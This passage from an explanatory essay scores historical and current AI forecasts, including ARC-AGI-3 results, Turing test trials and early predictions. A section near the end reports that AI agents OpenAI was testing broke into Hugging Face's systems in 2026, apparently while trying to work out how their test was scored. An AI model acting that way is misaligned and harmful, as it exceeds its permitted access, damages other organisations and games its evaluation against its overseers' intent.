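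Some critics regard the Provider Adapter as an unfair aid. A harness can do work that the model would otherwise have to do. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without special help and 97.1 per cent with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed using other ARC-AGI-3 games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter gave Astra a memory but no hints about the games, and human testers also remember their own thoughts. The Provider Adapter score is therefore a reasonable measure of what the whole system can learn, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

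ARC Prize's *Results* lists similar scores for later models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46 per cent in October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 and GPT-6.2 scored 100. The list does not name the harness, but its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score, not the Standard harness score. The new scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7 or 30.16, but they do suggest that OpenAI's rivals caught up within about two months.

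Other new models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles, and 81.7 per cent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. High scores on the first two tests were a poor indicator of success on the third, even though the same designers made all three.

### What came from games and what came from text

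The first programs to make much progress on ARC-AGI-3 used methods from the game-playing tradition. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, first place went to a small neural network that used reinforcement learning to find out which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions connecting them, much like a game tree. They scored 12.58 and 6.71 per cent. Both relied on trying a great many actions, which the final scoring rules would have penalised heavily. The preview allowed up to 96,000 steps a game and counted actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

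Reinforcement learning contributed more as a way to train language models than as a way to play games. In 2017 OpenAI researchers tested one such method, proximal policy optimisation, on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used it to train language models, including the first ChatGPT, to give answers that people rated highly.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a related method in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct ones more likely. One version's score on the AIME rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. The checked answers guide training as the results of games did for AlphaZero.

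Tree search transferred less well to language models. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo had used, but abandoned it. A chess player has about 35 possible moves per turn, while a language model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so a sequence of ten pieces has about 10^50 possibilities. DeepSeek found it hard, too, to train a network to score a half-finished argument, the same obstacle that had held back Go programs. Its reasoning model instead writes out one long series of steps, during which it may identify a mistake and go back.

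Most of the model's knowledge came from text, and the rewards would have been useless without that knowledge. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even a random game of chess has a result to learn from. A program that started with random letters would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have no successes to learn from. But text alone was not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models trained only to predict text still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Turing had also expected his child machine to need language as well as rewards.

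The transfer claim is therefore partly right, because learning from rewards did carry over from games, but mainly to subjects where a program can check the answer. The foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions more easily than clerical work such as deciding whether a form makes sense.

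Search has also returned, but a model can now write the programs that people in the 1950s had to write for each game. ARC Prize tested Astra with another harness, PRO-LONG, that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. In other games it wrote search algorithms.

### The dispute over general intelligence

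On the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later look back and say AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia wrote more bluntly that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so he has a financial interest in the claim.

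Astra is better evidence for Brockman's view than Deep Blue or AlphaGo. It worked out unfamiliar games without instructions. Under the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The same model also writes software, solves research-level mathematics and drafts legal documents, so the old objection that a champion program can do only one thing doesn't apply to it.

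The result is more impressive because ARC Prize's designers had expected that even models able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people. They now say that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

They nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is close to Chollet's, requires a system to be able to learn everything that people can learn, and to learn it no less efficiently than they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of that ability. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. A new library assistant, by contrast, has to deal with changing priorities and with readers who don't know what they want. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch, before Astra succeeded, that a perfect score would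 not be proof of AGI. But it also wanted the official scores to help the public sense how close models were to human-level intelligence. That is a version of the indicator claim, and the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is hard to interpret as a measure of progress towards that level.

The definition's efficiency requirement can also be interpreted in different ways. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not the reasoning between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses. Measured by cost, Astra was about 27 times less efficient. This is weak evidence against its ability to learn, since computing may become cheaper, but it matters for whether machines can replace workers.

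A more serious doubt is whether the games were new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers had probably trained on data like the earlier ARC puzzles, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. Training on enough imitation games might raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 too. ARC Prize kept the test games hidden and made them unlike the public ones, and it did not accuse OpenAI of training Astra on imitations. But outsiders can't rule this out, because they can't inspect the training data.

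Other critics focus on reliability. The business professor Ethan Mollick uses the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. Manolo Remiddi, whom Entrepreneur also cites, sets a much stricter standard, requiring that people can trust the output without checking it. Few human employees would meet that standard, so it is a poor definition of human-level intelligence, though it is a sensible requirement for delegating work to a system.

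OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and performance at games is only indirect evidence of the ability to do that work. OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on tasks from real occupations, is more relevant, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that the company had not reported a GDPval result for Astra.

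## How the early forecasts turned out

Most of the early forecast dates passed long before anyone could claim that a machine was generally intelligent, as some people did in 2026. In the table below, "too early" means that the forecast date came before the event. Where the forecaster gave a range, the error is measured from the end of the range. If the event had not happened by late 2026, the table gives a minimum error.

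| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Program fools average interrogators in 30% of five-minute games | About 2000 | Trials of 2023 to 2025 | 23 to 25 years too early |
| Turing, 1950 | People can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Not by 2000 | No agreed date |
| Turing, 1952 | No machine stands a chance with no questions barred | Until 2052 | Open | None yet |
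| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest | At least 29 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | Not by 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Not by 2026 | At least 59 years too early |
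| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Arguably the 2020s | At least 31 years too early |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not by 2026 | At least 46 years too early |
| Good, 1962 | Machine starts an explosion in science | 1978 | Not by 2026 | At least 48 years too early |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Not by 2026 | At least 26 years too early |
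| Minsky, 1967 | Few compartments of intellect beyond machines | 1987 to 2002 | Arguable in 2026 | Over 20 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Program beats David Levy at chess | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not by 2026 | At least 22 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Human-level machine | 1982 to 2477 | Open | None yet |

Some of these misses are worse than others. If Good's "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, his squared error for 2000 is 0.36, only somewhat worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50 per cent. If Simon was 95 per cent sure about 1980, his squared error is 0.90. Minsky said in 1961 only that machines "may" surpass people, so nobody can score his statement.

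### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Deep Blue beat Kasparov almost forty years after Simon and Newell made their prediction, and 29 and a half years after their ten-year deadline. It won a match rather than the official title, but the prediction was about strength of play, so the match is a fair test.

To count, the theorem should be new, mathematicians should think it important, and the computer should find the proof. No theorem met this standard by 1967. A good candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Even this proof doesn't quite fit the prediction that a computer would "discover" the theorem as well as prove it, because a person had proposed the conjecture.

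The music prediction counts as fulfilled only if a panel of critics with no stake in the project praises the music for its own sake. One judge's interest in the Illinois computer's work in 1957 falls well short of that. By the 1990s the composer David Cope had a program whose imitations of Bach convinced some listeners, but much of the value of such imitations comes from Bach's own work. The prediction failed by this standard, though nobody can say exactly when a computer first met the standard.

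The psychology prediction would be right if more than half of the theories in the main journals were programs or statements about programs. Many psychologists started to describe memory and attention as information processing, so Simon and Newell were right about the direction of one branch of psychology. Most theories of personality or social behaviour never took this form.

None of the four predictions had come true by November 1967, but Simon later defended them. When William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him in September 1998 to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon gave the reference and called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, and added in brackets that some people never seem to learn.

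Simon didn't explain what he meant by success. If he meant that a computer did eventually beat the champion, a forecast of "some day" would have been as successful as his forecast of ten years. He may have been thinking of the defence he gave Berliner, that such predictions set goals for the field.

### The Goostman claim and the trials of 2023 to 2025

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and ten of 30 judges took it for a person after five minutes of typed conversation. The organisers used 30 per cent as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from Turing's forecast for about 2000 and is not the criterion of the test. Goostman therefore fulfilled the forecast at most, and did so about 14 years late.

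Even that is doubtful. The program posed as a boy writing in a second language, which excused odd grammar and gaps in knowledge and made many of an interrogator's best questions useless. There were also only 30 judges, and the program would have missed the mark if it had fooled eight of them instead of ten. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that used simple scripts, fools roughly 20 per cent of interrogators in modern trials. A program no better than ELIZA would have about a 6 per cent chance of fooling ten or more of 30 judges.

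Much stronger evidence appeared in 2023. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt, or set of instructions. Real people passed in 66 per cent. Using the result for the best prompt favours the program, and the interrogators judged one partner at a time, whereas Turing's compared a person with a machine. Still, 49.7 per cent is well above 30 per cent. *Who are you?* describes another online game, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players talking to a program identified it only 60 per cent of the time.

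Jones and Bergen's 2025 trial came closer to Turing's design. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes the version that a journal published in May 2026:

1. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and, for a second study, 158 people from an online survey platform. They assigned each at random to be an interrogator or a human witness.
2. The interrogator saw a split screen and exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, for five minutes.
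3. The interrogator then chose which one was the person.
4. Some programs received only a basic prompt, which said that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

The researchers later repeated the trial with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations.

| Program | Persona? | Minutes | Judged human |
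|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% |

Critics often object that the success depended on a persona that the researchers wrote. Without it, the two leading models scored 36 and 38 per cent. Both scores are well below 50 per cent, which matters if passing means that interrogators can't tell the program from a person. The objection matters much less for Turing's forecast, because both scores are above his 30 per cent. ELIZA's score is a bigger problem for the forecast. This script from the 1960s reached 23 per cent, only seven points short of Turing's mark, so the mark was never demanding.

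*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that the models have passed only a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well. It also argues that no machine should score above 50 per cent, so a result like 73 per cent is a sign of a flawed experiment. The first point is fair, but Turing's forecast was about a short, simple version. The second assumes that interrogators have no false ideas about how people write. If they expect a real person to make typing errors and use slang, a program that does so can seem more human than a witness who writes carefully.

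Turing expected success from a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12, or 6,500 times his figure. Programs have reached the performance he forecast, at least 23 years later than he expected, but these trials did not show that a program of the size he named could do so.

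Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That forecast failed. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Drew McDermott still had to argue against people who denied that the machine thought about chess.

### Longer trials and the forecast for 2052

Turing's 1952 forecast was for a test without the five-minute limit, in which the interrogator could ask anything. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) also set no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. The researchers thought it might take several more generations of models before such a strict test was worth repeating.

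A later model, ChatGPT 5.2, did better in a test in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They also had the model write its own persona, which partly answers the objection about researchers' prompts. Thirty-six judges each questioned a person and the model for as long as they liked. Seventeen chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

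Half of the judges began by looking at language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but assessments based on language were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories and feelings worked somewhat better.

But the Finnish result is weaker than "passing" suggests. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small trial. If no judges had been undecided, 23 of the 36 (64 per cent) could have been right and the model would still have passed. The games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, far fewer than Newman could have asked in an hour, because they were also answering someone else's questions.

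The result also depends on who asks the questions. In an earlier trial among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen mention, a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Other recent trials also found remaining differences between models and humans. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into group discussions, and reports that people still sometimes mistook models for humans, but that human traits remained partly identifiable. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks, including conversation and describing pictures, and found that the gap between models and humans was narrowing.

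Turing's 1952 forecast that no machine would stand "any chance" in his imitation game before 2052 is still open. It may well turn out to be too cautious, because a machine that fooled a determined questioner in even one game in ten would have some chance. A trial could settle this by giving expert interrogators several hours and unlimited questions.

### Wiener's warning after the incidents of 2026

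Wiener had expected trouble when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene and its instructions do not capture what those people want. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company concluded a week after the attack ended that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored.

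The attack fits both of Wiener's conditions. It was over before the people responsible knew about it, and the agents were pursuing a goal the testers had not intended, though it was connected with the score.

But OpenAI was able to contain the agents once it found out. The incident therefore doesn't support Wiener's suggestion that machines escape effective control permanently, or Butler's prediction that machines will rule. Wiener gave no deadline, so we can't calculate how far off his timing was. His warning came true 66 years later in a case he could not have described in detail, and a conditional forecast without a date can hardly do better than that.

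### Scoring Michie's respondents

In Michie's 1972 survey, the 27 per cent who expected adult human-level machines by 1992 were wrong. The 32 per cent who chose 20 to 50 years were almost certainly wrong too, because when that period ended in 2022, language models could write essays but no machine could do the full range of an adult's intellectual work. The 42 per cent who expected it to take more than 50 years could still be right.

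Their answer was also the easiest to get right, since "more than 50 years" covers any date from 2023 on. Some people in the middle group may have chosen 50 years because it was the closest option to what they believed. If the people who date general intelligence to 2026 are right, the 50-year answer was only four years off, closer than any individual forecast of human-level machines in the table.

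### What the statistical studies found

A few famous forecasts can't show how well people predict in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The most common prediction was that human-level machine intelligence was about 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) fell between 16 and 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Four forecasts in the table above also fall in this range under Armstrong's rule: Simon's of 1960 (20 years) and Good's of 1959 (21), 1962 (16) and 1970 (24).

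Forecasters may choose such a date because it is near enough to make their work sound important and far enough away to spare them embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala considered the expert figures only weak evidence for this. They found less support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

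They also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts whatever the forecasters' motives. People become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters had no such feedback because nobody had built a human-level machine. They distinguished "grind", steady work that project managers can estimate, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Later progress in chess was largely grind. Forecasters often assumed that general intelligence would also take only grind, without showing that it needed no new ideas.

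Reducing each forecast to a single date took a good deal of judgment. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" gave a range or an end date. His data also include his own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised version of the database. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few entries, for a total of 65. It recorded two dates for each prediction instead of one, the first when the person's statement implied that AI was still unlikely and the second when it implied that AI was likely. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second, so most of the predicted dates were still in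 the future in 2026.

This analysis confirmed that the earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level machine intelligence less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for all predictions. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so by luck only one time in 64. People who made public statements also gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people in surveys. This is a good reason to give Michie's survey more weight than Simon's or Good's predictions when judging what researchers of the time believed.

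AI Impacts also found a mistake in one of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. The pair had noticed that 15 predictions already known to have failed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. But predictions with short timelines fail first, so the failures should have shorter timelines than the whole set if people's forecasting habits stay the same. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30, and that it has not arrived by the end of 2010. The failures are then three predictions of 10 years, two of 20 and one of 30, while the whole set contains four of each. If the two sets look alike instead, people's forecasting habits must have changed.

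A direct comparison shows that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level machine intelligence a similar number of years away. AI Impacts says that always predicting "20 years", regardless of what has happened in the meantime, looks bad for forecasters but can sometimes be reasonable. If a necessary discovery has a 3.4 per cent chance of happening each year, there is an even chance of waiting more than 20 years for it. After ten years without the discovery, the same calculation still gives 20 more years.

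Muehlhauser doubts that the 65 predictions represent expert opinion. About 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser's published counts add up to 75, not 65. The three groups total 46, which is 71 per cent of 65, so the remainder is probably 19, not the 29 he printed.) The people who collected the data worked for an institute with close ties to two of the groups. They found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992.

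He also argues that people exaggerate the early hype. Most early publications said nothing about how soon human-level machines would come, and sceptics had less reason than optimists to publish a date. After about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as a prospect for the next few decades, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. This is good evidence against the claim that the whole field was always promising human-level machines in 20 years, but Simon, Good and Minsky did publish dates and missed them.

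### Forecasts that were too cautious

Some forecasts about games were far too pessimistic. Hut expected Go to take a hundred years, but it took 19, so he overestimated the wait about fivefold. Levy's date for Go, about 2035, was 19 years too late. Simon and Newell had made the opposite error with chess, underestimating the wait about fourfold.

Nobody can yet show that a forecast of general intelligence is too late, because that error becomes visible only when general intelligence arrives. A forecast that is too early is proved wrong once its date passes. If general intelligence arrives in 2030, everyone who predicted 2100 will have been wrong by decades. Until it arrives, the record will make optimists look worse than cautious forecasters, even if the optimists are closer to the right date.

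### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 run from the present to the middle of the century:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI | Already here |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
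| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The Metaculus dates come from the forecasting website's July question list. The Decoder reported Clark's estimate in May. The Forecasting Research Institute published its figures in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions.

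Part of the gap arises because the forecasts concern different events. The institute requires a machine to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than being "weakly general". The expert forecast is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the typical expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. For such an expert, an even chance overall corresponds to the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8), which is later than its median and falls after 2050.

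The experts' forecast of 2050 is 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most popular in 2012. The forecast may still be right, but the date alone doesn't show whether the experts were responding to new evidence. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

OpenAI's date is a target, like the ones Simon defended to Berliner, and reflects the company's plans more than its expectations. Clark's forecast is closer to the standard that the 1957 predictions failed to meet, because it has a deadline, the end of 2028, and a probability, 60%. His squared error will be 0.16 if the event happens by then and 0.36 if it doesn't. Before the forecast can be scored, someone will have to decide what "no human involvement" means for a project on which people choose the goals, pay for the computers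 and can stop the work.
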